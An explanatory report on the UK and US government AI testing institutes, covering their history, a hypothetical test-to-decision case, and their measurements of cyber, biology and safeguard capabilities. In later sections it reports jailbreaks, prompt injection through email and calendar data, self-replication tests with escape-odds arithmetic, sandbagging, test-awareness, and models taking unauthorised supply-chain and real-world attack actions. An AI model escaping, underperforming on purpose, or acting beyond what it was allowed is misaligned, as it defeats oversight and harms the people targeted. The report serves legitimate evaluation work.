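# Government AI testing institutes: what they can measure, what they cost, and whether their results should bind developers

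## What is a government AI testing institute, and what is it for?

A government AI testing institute is a public body that evaluates advanced AI models, often before their developers release them, and reports its findings to ministers, the developers and sometimes the public. The two best known are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), in the British science department, and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in the US Commerce Department. Each started in November 2023 as an "AI Safety Institute", and neither can stop a company from releasing a model.

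These institutes mainly test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A single model may write software, draft a contract and explain a chemistry paper. It acquires these abilities through training on vast amounts of text and other data, rather than from a developer programming each one. When training ends, nobody has a full list of its abilities, so someone has to test the model to find out what it can do.

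An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what a user can make it do. These can differ for the same model. It may be able to write malicious code, never volunteer any, and still produce some for a user who presents the request as part of a story. Testing what a user can make the model do tests its safeguards, the measures meant to stop it from giving harmful help, such as trained refusals and filters that block certain answers.

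### Why governments wanted testers of their own

At first the companies did most of this testing themselves, or invited outsiders they chose. After ChatGPT was released to the public at the end of 2022, that arrangement began to seem inadequate. A developer knows its model better than anyone, but it also has a product to sell and rivals to beat. Governments were about to make policy on a technology they knew mostly through developers' accounts.

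Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, later set out the official case in a ministerial statement, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). Kyle wanted scientific tests to show the government what new models could do and what risks they posed. He wanted the tests to cover all models, open or closed, "regardless of their jurisdiction of origin". Such broad coverage is hard to achieve without a public tester, because American companies have little reason to examine a Chinese competitor's model on behalf of the British public.

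Kyle also named the institute's partners in government, including the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre. These partnerships suggest a more practical reason for governments to do the testing. To judge whether a chatbot's answer would really help someone build a weapon, a tester may need knowledge that states keep secret and most companies lack.

### How the two institutes began and changed their names

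The British body grew out of the Foundation Model Taskforce. The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), an entry in a database of national AI policies, dates the taskforce from April 2023. The team's first progress report, listed on the AI Security Institute's website, came out on 7 September and covered "our first 11 weeks", so the work seems to have started in late June. In early November the government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where world leaders and top companies agreed on the importance of testing, and the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. By February 2024 its staff had begun testing models before release. The OECD's analysts call it the world's first government-backed AI safety body and the model for later ones elsewhere.

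Kyle renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Accounts differ on how much else changed. The OECD's analysts describe a broader mandate that included AI-enabled cyber threats. Kyle wrote that the new name "better reflects the team's essential remit", and that the staff had always concentrated on serious risks with security implications and had never focused on free speech or bias. The record mostly supports Kyle's account. The institute had already tested models for cyber abilities by May 2024, and the clearest addition in the ministerial statement was a team working with the Home Office on criminal misuse. The institute also still lists an older safety question among its research areas, whether AI systems could evade attempts to control them.

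The American institute, like the British one, dates from November 2023. On 1 November the US government published President Joe Biden's order on safe and trustworthy AI, the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023). According to a wiki entry, EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, the institute was announced at the Bletchley summit. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In April 2024 the two institutes agreed to test models together, and by the end of that year they had jointly examined one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI before release.

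The American body then changed its name twice. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on 3 June 2025 that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he justified the change by saying that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". On 29 September 2026, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), President Donald Trump signed an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". By 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) was using the present name, CAISSI.

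Giella (2026) explained in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order defines Super Intelligence as whatever federal law already defines as artificial intelligence. Researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean machines cleverer than people, so a newcomer could easily misunderstand what CAISSI works on. Existing rules, contracts and grants keep the old wording, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. The institute's tasks also barely changed. The six listed on its current page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, match Lutnick's 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

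Kyle and Lutnick each made their change by announcing it, without a vote. Legislators can protect an institute by codifying it, which means setting it up in a statute so that ministers or a president cannot abolish it on their own.

### Testing, standards, advice and regulation

Arguments about these institutes often go wrong because people confuse four jobs: testing models, setting standards, advising government, and regulating. The confusion is understandable, since a single agency may do all four in other industries. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report by Garance Burke, gives the example of cars. Staff at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash cars with dummies inside into walls, analyse the data, share it with the public, and prescribe national safety standards that carmakers must meet.

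UK AISI tests leading AI models before and after release. CAISI leads unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cyber-attacks and biological or chemical weapons. These tests provide information about a model, but a UK AISI test does not license the model or certify it as safe. A developer's mention of such a test in its publicity does not show that the model did well.

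"Standards" is the most ambiguous of the four words, because it covers both binding rules and voluntary recommendations. The car agency writes binding rules. CAISSI writes guidelines and helps industry develop voluntary standards, many of them about how to measure things properly. For example, NIST is taking public comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft guide to evaluating uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with a model than without it. A developer could ignore the finished guide without breaking the law. UK AISI contributes to international standards work and gives away Inspect, the software it built for running evaluations.

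Advice is the least visible job and may be the one that depends most on the others, because testing models gives advisers information that ministers can't get from the press. UK AISI informs policymakers in Britain and in allied governments about new capabilities and risks, and the OECD's database classifies it as an advisory body. CAISI also advises the government as a buyer of AI. It has an agreement to support the evaluation of AI systems during procurement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies.

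Regulating means making rules with legal force and penalising those who break them. UK AISI describes itself as a research organisation and claims no such power. The EA Crux Project's entry states that the American institute lacked direct regulatory authority, and CAISI's current tasks do not include any. One of those tasks is to represent US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. Most institutes in other countries also do the first three jobs but do not regulate. In some of those countries another body regulates, and in others none does.

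### The seven steps from a test to a change in the world

A test by itself makes no one safer, because seven steps separate it from any change in what a developer does: access, elicitation, result, interpretation, comparison with a threshold, decision, and enforcement. A hypothetical case shows who controls each step. Suppose a company called Halden has trained a frontier model, Tern, and plans to release it in six weeks. Halden's home country has a testing institute without legal powers.

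The institute first needs *pre-deployment access*, which lets an outside tester use a model before its public release. It asks Halden, which offers three weeks but could have offered three days or not replied. Access is also voluntary in the United States. CAISI works through voluntary agreements with developers, and an executive order of June 2026 "encourages" them to give the government 30 days with a model before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The terms of access matter as much as the time. Halden is generous in letting the testers use Tern both with and without its safeguards, but it keeps the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, on its own computers.

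If Halden had published the model's weights for anyone to download, the institute could have tested it without permission. CAISSI has evaluated several Chinese open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in 2026. The drawback is that by the time testers can download such a model, everyone else can too.

The next step is *elicitation*, which means drawing out a model's full ability through tools, prompting, training or computing time. The institute wants to know whether Tern would help an untrained person make a biological weapon. It cannot ethically test that directly, so its scientists choose a harmless laboratory procedure that requires some of the same skills. On the first day Tern does badly and loses track of the longer tasks. The engineers then give it a search tool, clearer instructions and more computing time, and it improves a great deal. If they had stopped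 after the first day, they would have recorded a much weaker model, and a reader of their report might have underestimated the danger. Another difficulty is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, because a model that can tell may behave differently than it would with an ordinary user.

The *result* is the record of what happened, before anyone judges whether the effect is large. Suppose volunteers using an ordinary internet search complete 30 per cent of the procedure correctly, and a similar group with Tern's help completes 55 per cent. The measured uplift is 25 percentage points.

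Saying so is *interpretation*, and reasonable people can disagree about it. The institute's biologists think the harmless procedure resembles the dangerous one in its middle stages, but it leaves out obtaining the materials, which may be the harder part. Halden's scientists emphasise that gap. Another team at the institute has found a way round Tern's safeguards after four days of trying. From this evidence, the institute concludes that Tern would give an untrained person meaningful help and that its safeguards would delay a patient attacker but not stop one. It sends this judgement to Halden and the responsible minister, and advises that Halden repair the safeguards before release.

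The institute has now done everything it can on its own authority. Its staff can keep talking to Halden, and Halden may well listen, but only others can take the remaining steps.

The *comparison with a threshold* requires someone to have already set a level of capability or risk at which a stated action is due. The only threshold for Tern is in Halden's safety framework, a policy that a developer publishes to link thresholds to safeguards or pauses. In it, Halden promises to hold back any model that gives "significant" help to untrained people. Halden chose the word, can revise it, and decides whether 25 points counts as significant. The institute thinks it does, but Halden's managers, aware of the biologists' doubts about materials, decide that Tern falls just short.

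Halden's *decision* is to release Tern on the planned date with one additional filter. It gives the institute's work two sentences in the system card, the report a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and their results. The advice has had some effect, since Halden would not have added the filter without it. UK AISI claims this sort of influence when it says that close collaboration with companies lets it "support their safety-related decisions". But Halden has not made the full repair that the institute asked for, and it was not obliged to make any.

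*Enforcement* would mean that someone could hold Halden to its own framework or overrule the company's interpretation of it. In this story, nobody can. The minister can call the company, criticise it in public, or ask parliament for a new law that will come too late for Tern. A government that wanted more power could get it without taking over the whole sequence. It could compel access and leave every later choice to the developer. It could set the threshold itself and let an independent tester determine when a model has crossed it. Or it could let a regulator delay a release while the institute continues to give advice.

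## What can the institutes measure?

The invented test of Tern produced one number, an uplift of 25 percentage points. Real institutes report results in several units, such as the share of hacking exercises a model completes or the hours an expert needs to get round its safeguards. These two measures can't be converted into each other, and neither measures danger directly.

The fullest public collection of institute test results is UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, which pools two years of tests on more than 30 systems. UK AISI planned regular editions, but the list of posts on its website showed no second one by late October 2026. The report covers models released between 2022 and October 2025. Staff usually ran each task ten times on each model, and many charts show the best score any model had reached by a given date. These results don't name models or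 companies, so readers can see how the best scores have changed but not how a particular product did.

### Hacking exercises and simulated networks

The simplest cyber tests are self-contained exercises. UK AISI gives a model a target system with a weakness that the model has to find and exploit. Many exercises hide a short piece of text, known as a flag, that only a successful attack can reach, so a computer can mark the result without human judgement.

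UK AISI sorts the security exercises by the experience a person would need to complete them. The lowest level suits a technical person who knows little about security, such as a data analyst, and the highest, expert level, usually requires at least ten years in the field. In late 2023 the best models succeeded less than 9 per cent of the time at apprentice level (one to three years' experience). Two years later the best models succeeded half the time at that level, and in 2025 a model completed an expert-level exercise for the first time.

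UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the set of 70 exercises that the institute uses for comparisons over time. Only eight are expert-level, so one or two exercises can change the expert score substantially.

A real intrusion also involves a long chain of actions, and a model that can perform each one separately may still fail to complete the chain. UK AISI tests this in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with a series of weaknesses to exploit in turn. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. A full attack takes 32 steps, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Staff record how many steps a model completes, averaged over ten attempts, and how often it reaches the end. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model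 reads and writes.

Scores on the ranges rose quickly. In the Trends Report, models had become better at reaching the first of nine flags on one range but seldom reached the second or third. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May 2026 a late version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. It was also the first model to finish the institute's other range, Cooling Tower, which it did in three of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones three times. An earlier version of Mythos Preview had done worse, so a score applies only to the version tested and can go out of date before the model's name changes.

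In July the British and American institutes together tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average and finished once in ten attempts. The strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps.

They also ran ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University that uses 41 real vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each vulnerability, the model builds the most powerful attack it can, and its score is the share of milestones it reaches. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent. The leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any code on the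 target, while the best models did so for about 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities.

It is harder to tell how a model would perform against a well-defended company. The Last Ones begins after the attacker has got into the network. Nobody is guarding the network, models aren't penalised for setting off alarms, and the designers left a path to the end. UK AISI and CAISSI concluded from Kimi K3's single success that it could attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own if someone told it to and gave it access. That seems a fair conclusion, but it doesn't extend to a bank with a security team. UK AISI is adding active defences to its ranges.

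### The length of task a model can finish

Percentage scores stop rising once models complete nearly every task. The task-length measure, which UK AISI took from the non-profit research group METR, instead expresses a model's ability in human working time.

The testers first time skilled people on the exercises. UK AISI did this for more than a third of its self-contained cyber exercises and relied on expert estimates for the rest. The testers then run a model on the exercises and record how often it succeeds at each. Success generally becomes rarer as the exercises get longer, so they fit a curve to the success rates and find the length at which it crosses 50 per cent. That length is the model's *time horizon*. A horizon of one hour means the model succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour, though the model itself may need only minutes.

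One common curve gives the model's odds of success as (H/t)^k, where H is the time horizon, t is the time a person needs for the task, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If H is 60 minutes and k is 1, the odds are 1 to 1 on a 60-minute task, a success rate of 50 per cent. They are 2 to 1 on a 30-minute task, or 67 per cent, and 1 to 2 on a two-hour task, or 33 per cent.

Succeeding half the time isn't good enough for many purposes, so a tester may require a higher success rate. A rate of 80 per cent means odds of 4 to 1, which the model in the example reaches on tasks of 15 minutes. Its horizon is therefore 15 minutes at 80 per cent, compared with an hour at 50 per cent. UK AISI's Trends Report used 50 per cent and its May 2026 post used 80, so the horizons they give aren't directly comparable. At 80 per cent, UK AISI put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5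 at 16 minutes.

In November 2025 the institute estimated that horizons on its cyber tasks were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, when developers released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. The stricter mark doesn't explain the change, since the eight-month estimate was the same at 50 and 80 per cent.

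The length of the tasks that models could reliably complete doubled about every five months, or grew roughly fivefold in a year. The unrounded doubling time of 4.7 months gives a factor of 5.9, and the older estimate of eight months would have given 2.8.

This estimate comes from a small number of models, so UK AISI checked whether it depended on any one of them. With any single model left out, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's results on software tasks, a related but broader skill, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months. Two separate sets of tasks would be unlikely to agree this closely by chance.

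Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were then well above the trend. UK AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend, partly because its exercises had become too easy. The longest takes a person 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time. If a model's success rate hardly falls as tasks get longer, nobody can say at what length it would drop below 80 per cent, so the upper limits on the two models' horizons are very uncertain.

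The institute limited the models to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, a fortieth of the allowance on the ranges, because without that cap the newest models succeed too often for staff to calculate a horizon. So the published figures are better for comparing models than for showing the most that any one of them can do. They also cover models only up to spring 2026, and by September UK AISI was reporting on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

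### Biology and chemistry

A hacking exercise can be a small-scale version of a real attack, but in biology and chemistry the institutes have to use harmless substitutes, as in the test of Tern.

The cheapest method is a written exam. UK AISI has two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one in biology and one in chemistry, on subjects such as experiment design and laboratory technique. People with doctorates or similar experience scored 38 per cent in biology and 48 per cent in chemistry. Models first beat the biologists in early 2024. By late 2025 the best model scored up to 60 per cent higher than the biologists, which is a score of about 61 per cent and still leaves more than a third of the marks lost.

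A model that knows the answers may still be a poor guide to an experiment. UK AISI therefore has models write protocols (step-by-step laboratory instructions) and scores them from 1 to 10 for feasibility. A protocol that scores below 5 lacks something essential. Other AI models score the protocols, and the institute checked the scores by having selected protocols tried in a real laboratory. Models began to write feasible protocols in late 2024. They also became good at working out why an experiment had gone wrong. Human experts scored 44 per cent on questions of this kind, and the best models scored about 83 per cent.

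Uplift studies come closer to what governments want to know because they measure what people achieve with AI. In one study that UK AISI reported, non-experts wrote protocols for viral recovery, a virology procedure. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those with AI as for those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

The 4.7 figure is a ratio of odds, not of success rates, so the number of people AI makes newly capable depends on how many would have succeeded with the internet alone. If 20 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, their odds would be 1 to 4, and multiplying those odds by 4.7 would give the AI group a success rate of 54 per cent. If only 5 per cent had succeeded, the AI group's rate would be about 20 per cent.

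Even if a protocol is feasible, a novice may not be able to carry it out. In UK AISI's internal studies, novices with access to a model could succeed at hard tasks in a wet laboratory, where people handle chemicals and living material. Those who consulted the model more were more likely to succeed, but this may be because the most careful participants asked more questions.

In 2025, models could look up the DNA sequences for a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that genetic engineers use, but still struggled to design one from start to finish. More recently, UK AISI tested whether coding agents, models that write and run software by themselves, could rebuild specialised biological AI tools from limited published information. If they can, a developer achieves less by restricting access to the original tool.

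A high score in any of these tests doesn't show whether a person could obtain the materials, pay for the work and practise without anyone noticing. UK AISI also withholds the details of its riskiest tasks to prevent misuse, which is sensible but means outsiders can't judge how closely the tasks resemble the real work.

### Safeguards

Staff test safeguards by posing as attackers and trying to get answers that the developer's policies forbid. A method that gets past the safeguards is called a jailbreak, and a universal jailbreak works across many kinds of harmful request. UK AISI scores a model by how long the institute's experts take to find a universal jailbreak.

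The best safeguards came to take much longer to break. UK AISI tested two leading models released six months apart. It broke the first model's safeguards in 10 minutes and the second's in more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. Both tests covered biological misuse, one of the areas that companies defend most heavily. Even so, the institute found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested.

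Other areas were much less secure. Simple methods that anyone could look up worked on some recent models, and a model that resisted attacks well on biology was often far easier to break on other subjects. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in resistance in data from a public attack competition, which UK AISI analysed with the company Gray Swan AI. The institute thinks most of the variation comes from how much work each company puts into its defences.

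CAISSI measures refusals instead of hours. It sends a model a fixed set of harmful requests and counts how many the model answers in full, first without a jailbreak and then with the most effective one from a collection of published jailbreaks. The fullest recent example is CAISSI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers an open-weight model from a Beijing company. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, but it refused none of the ten attack-building tasks that CAISSI gave it without malicious wording. It answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models in the comparison, but less often than the other Chinese models.

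A model that stops refusing may still provide little useful information, so CAISSI also measured how much relevant detail the answers contained. It found that published jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed. It didn't check whether the answers about biology were correct.

CAISSI also tests whether an attacker can harm a model's user by planting instructions for the model in the email or calendar it is working through. None of 31 published attacks of this kind succeeded against GLM-5.2. When CAISSI's software tailored attacks to each model, GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than the other open-weight models did, but not as long as the American closed models.

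For an open-weight model, these scores measure only how easily people can misuse it through prompting. Anyone who has the weights can alter the model to remove its refusals. Developers could instead leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model learns less that could be misused. In October 2026, UK AISI reported that this had worked well in open-weight protein models, but that further training might undo it.

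### Autonomy and loss of control

Autonomy tests measure how much a model can do on its own. In late 2023 the best models succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time at software tasks that would take a person an hour or more. By mid-2025 they succeeded more than 40 per cent of the time, according to UK AISI. The ability to work without direction is useful to an employer, but it would also help a model that was acting against its developer's wishes.

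UK AISI looks for more specific warning signs with RepliBench, a set of tasks about self-replication, in which a model copies itself to other computers. The tasks include buying computing time and passing financial services' identity checks. The best model of early 2023 scored below 5 per cent on the 11 tasks the institute tracks. By summer 2025, two models had passed 60 per cent. They were best at obtaining money and computing power, but they struggled to copy themselves to new machines and stay there.

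A model that averages 60 per cent on the tasks would have a much lower chance of escaping, because a real escape would require it to complete several stages in a row without being detected. If there were four independent stages and the model had a 60 per cent chance at each, it would get through all four about 13 per cent of the time. The tasks are also simplified versions of the real actions, so even 13 per cent is too high an estimate.

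A model that could copy itself might never do so, so the institute also studies what models tend to do. One worrying tendency would be sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test. Models could do this when told to, but UK AISI searched more than 2,700 records of past tests and found none in which a model wrote in its reasoning that it intended to underperform. In a few cases, models detected that they were being tested and acted differently.

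In September 2026 UK AISI reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (attacks through software or services that the victim relies on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. The institute also disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during one of its own routine cyber tests. Its later investigation concerned a model called Mythos 5. A simulation can show that a model will break rules in a situation that testers have built, but not how often such situations come up in ordinary work. The real incident shows that this behaviour also occurs outside simulations.

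### Effects on ordinary users

UK AISI studies everyday chatbot use as well as attackers and runaway models. In a survey of nearly 2,500 British voters, 32 per cent of chatbot users, or 13 per cent of eligible voters, had used one to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election. The institute then ran an experiment comparing chatbots with ordinary internet searches. Chatbots increased belief in accurate information and reduced belief in misinformation by almost exactly as much as searches did.

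UK AISI also found that larger models were better at changing people's political opinions in conversation, and that some techniques that made models more persuasive made their claims less accurate. Looking something up is different from talking to a model that someone has set up to persuade, so a result about one shouldn't reassure anyone about the other. Other researchers have found larger effects on belief in misinformation than UK AISI did.

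### How far behind are Chinese open-weight models?

CAISI's assessments of Chinese models go back at least to September 2025, when it reported that DeepSeek's models lagged American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. That November, it judged Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. The cost result was different in 2026, when CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and found it more cost-efficient than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American competitor on cost, on five of seven benchmarks. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that the DeepSeek model ranged from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive, depending on the task.

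The GLM-5.2 assessment shows how these comparisons work. Z.ai released the model on 16 June 2026, and CAISSI (2026) finished testing it on 8 July. The staff downloaded the weights and ran the model on servers they controlled, with the settings that Z.ai recommends. They reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to check that they had set it up properly. For the capability tests, they used versions of the American models without the outer layer of safeguards, so that refusals wouldn't lower the scores.

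The table gives some of the scores from CAISSI, in per cent.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (building attacks) | 21.4 | no score | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond (hacking exercises) | 39.3 | 32 (estimate) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
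| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school mathematics) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

The five models score almost the same on science and mathematics because they all get nearly everything right. They differ more in hacking and software. PortBench, a software test, is particularly informative because CAISSI wrote it and keeps it private. A model may do well on a public test because the questions were in its training data. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but on PortBench, which no developer had seen, CAISSI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6.

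Small choices in the set-up also affect the scores. GLM-5.2's mathematics results were 5 to 10 per cent lower without a prompt that Z.ai supplied. Its ExploitBench score was 21.4 per cent in the earlier report and 24 per cent in the joint report on Kimi K3 two weeks later, so it is safer to compare scores within one report than across reports.

CAISSI turns a table like this into a single ranking using item response theory, a method from school testing. Each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of success is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). When ability equals difficulty, the chance is one half. CAISSI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, which for the overall ranking came from 35 models and 15 benchmarks. It then scales the abilities so that a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model solves a task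 half the time, a model 400 points above it should solve that task about 91 per cent of the time.

The method can place models on one scale even when they haven't all taken the same tests. But it assumes that a single number can describe a model's ability, so a model that is strong at mathematics but weak at hacking will get a middling score that fits neither. CAISI partly deals with this by calculating a separate cyber scale. Kimi K3's place on that scale is based on ExploitBench alone, so its margin of error is wider than the other models'.

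The "months behind" figure comes from finding an American model with a similar score and comparing release dates. Overall, GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. On cyber tasks it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. UK AISI got similar results from its own tests, in which GLM-5.2 performed like Opus 4.6 on the self-contained exercises and like Opus 4.5 on the ranges, putting it four to seven months behind. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models.

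A lag of a few months can mean a large gap in ability. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, a model seven months behind manages tasks only about a third as long. For someone defending a hospital's computers, though, the number of months matters more, because criminals may be able to download a model with similar abilities, and without the safeguards, within months of a closed model gaining them. Using it may also be cheap. UK AISI estimates that one full attempt at a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Whether open models will catch up with the larger jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made is still uncertain.

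These comparisons rank models by ability but provide much less information about other differences between them. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in November that the behaviour and security of Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. CAISSI's tests of hijacking and safeguards address part of that concern. But because CAISSI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, its results may not hold for people who use the model through Z.ai's online service. The assessments also become outdated quickly. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August, according to NIST, four weeks after CAISSI published its findings on GLM-5.2.

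### NIST's new testing platform

In July 2026 a different part of NIST, the Technology Test and Evaluation Division, opened the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), a platform for more everyday measurements (NIST, 2026). Its first three tasks involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety, rather than testing for dangerous abilities.

The main purpose of NIST's programme is to keep test data away from developers. An organisation with unpublished data can submit it along with a useful task, and NIST runs models on it in a closed environment. The data's owner learns which models perform the task best, and developers see how their models compare without being able to train on the questions. Taking part is voluntary for both data owners and developers.

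AITE started with three tests and results for one model. NIST's road map (2026) describes four phases of growth, eventually reaching hundreds of tasks and using sensitive but unclassified government data. How fast it grows depends on NIST's capacity and on how many people take part. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* page lists August 2026 as the start of the evaluations. NIST plans a public leaderboard showing each model's name, its scores and their uncertainty.

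## How far can a test result be trusted?

Success on a capability test is stronger evidence than failure. A model that breaks into a simulated network clearly has the ability to do so, but a failure may reflect poor tools, unclear instructions or too little computing time rather than a lack of ability. A score is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do. Safeguard tests can also underestimate what attackers could do. UK AISI's experts broke one model's safeguards in a little over seven hours, but a more skilled team might have needed only two.

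Errors like these make a model look less dangerous than it is, but cheating on a test can make it look more capable than it is. Testers therefore can't correct for both by adding a safety margin in one direction.

### Low scores and small budgets

UK AISI has measured the effect of one part of elicitation, the computing time a model gets. A model working on a long task uses tokens to read files, reason, try commands and fix its mistakes, and testers usually limit how many it can use. In July 2026 UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported that models solved about 8 per cent of the institute's self-contained hacking exercises only when staff raised that limit to 10 million tokens or more, and some exercises took up to 50 million. No model finished The Last Ones, the simulated company network, with fewer than 30 million.

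The effect on time horizons was larger. With 2.5 million tokens per exercise, the best models could reliably finish tasks that take a skilled person roughly two hours. The estimate rose to 14 hours with 50 million tokens. The longest exercise the institute described in May takes a person 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation. The estimate for one recent model rose from about 40 minutes to about four hours.

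UK AISI used a budget of 2.5 million tokens when it estimated that horizons were doubling every 4.7 months. For models released over the past year, the trend is about 60 per cent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. That difference would shorten a four-month doubling time to two and a half months.

Tests with low token limits miss so much because longer tasks need more tokens. The institute roughly estimates that a model uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week's work. A fixed limit therefore stops models on the longest tasks first, and the newest models are the most likely to have finished those tasks with more tokens. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reported the institute's warning that tests with low limits could distort decisions about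 whether to release a model. The institute added that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive".

Extra computing time raises scores much more on some tests than on others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), the research behind the briefing, covered up to 12 models and seven benchmarks. On very hard mathematics problems, raising the budget from 1 million tokens to 10 million added about 12 percentage points on average, although the set had only 12 problems. On a software benchmark that testers already run with large budgets, nearly doubling the limit added 0.3 points. Scores on medical conversations hardly changed. On the hacking exercises, all ten models were still improving when they reached the 50-million-token limit, so even those scores are lower bounds on what the models can do.

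Models could submit many answers, and the researchers generously counted a task as solved if any answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, resubmitting added 25 points when the models learned after each try whether they were right, and only 9 without that feedback. This scoring is reasonable for hacking, because an intruder finds out at once whether an attack has worked, but it would be less so for biology, where a novice may wait days to learn that an experiment has failed.

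A single score is hard to interpret without knowing the budget used in the test. The best remedy is to publish a curve of success against budget and to keep raising the budget until the curve flattens. UK AISI now tests models at several budgets and is trying to predict results at large budgets from runs at smaller ones.

### Models that recognise a test

Frontier models are good at telling tests from ordinary use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a project that included UK AISI staff, assembled 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models which were which. Each model's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 50 per cent. Scores ranged from 76 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 89 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, and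 the newest model from each of the three developers of closed models scored highest in its family.

Because the researchers asked directly, these figures are closer to an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted. Even so, UK AISI reported in April 2026 that OpenClaw, an open-source agent running in an isolated test environment, had identified the institute by name and worked out a timeline of some of its research.

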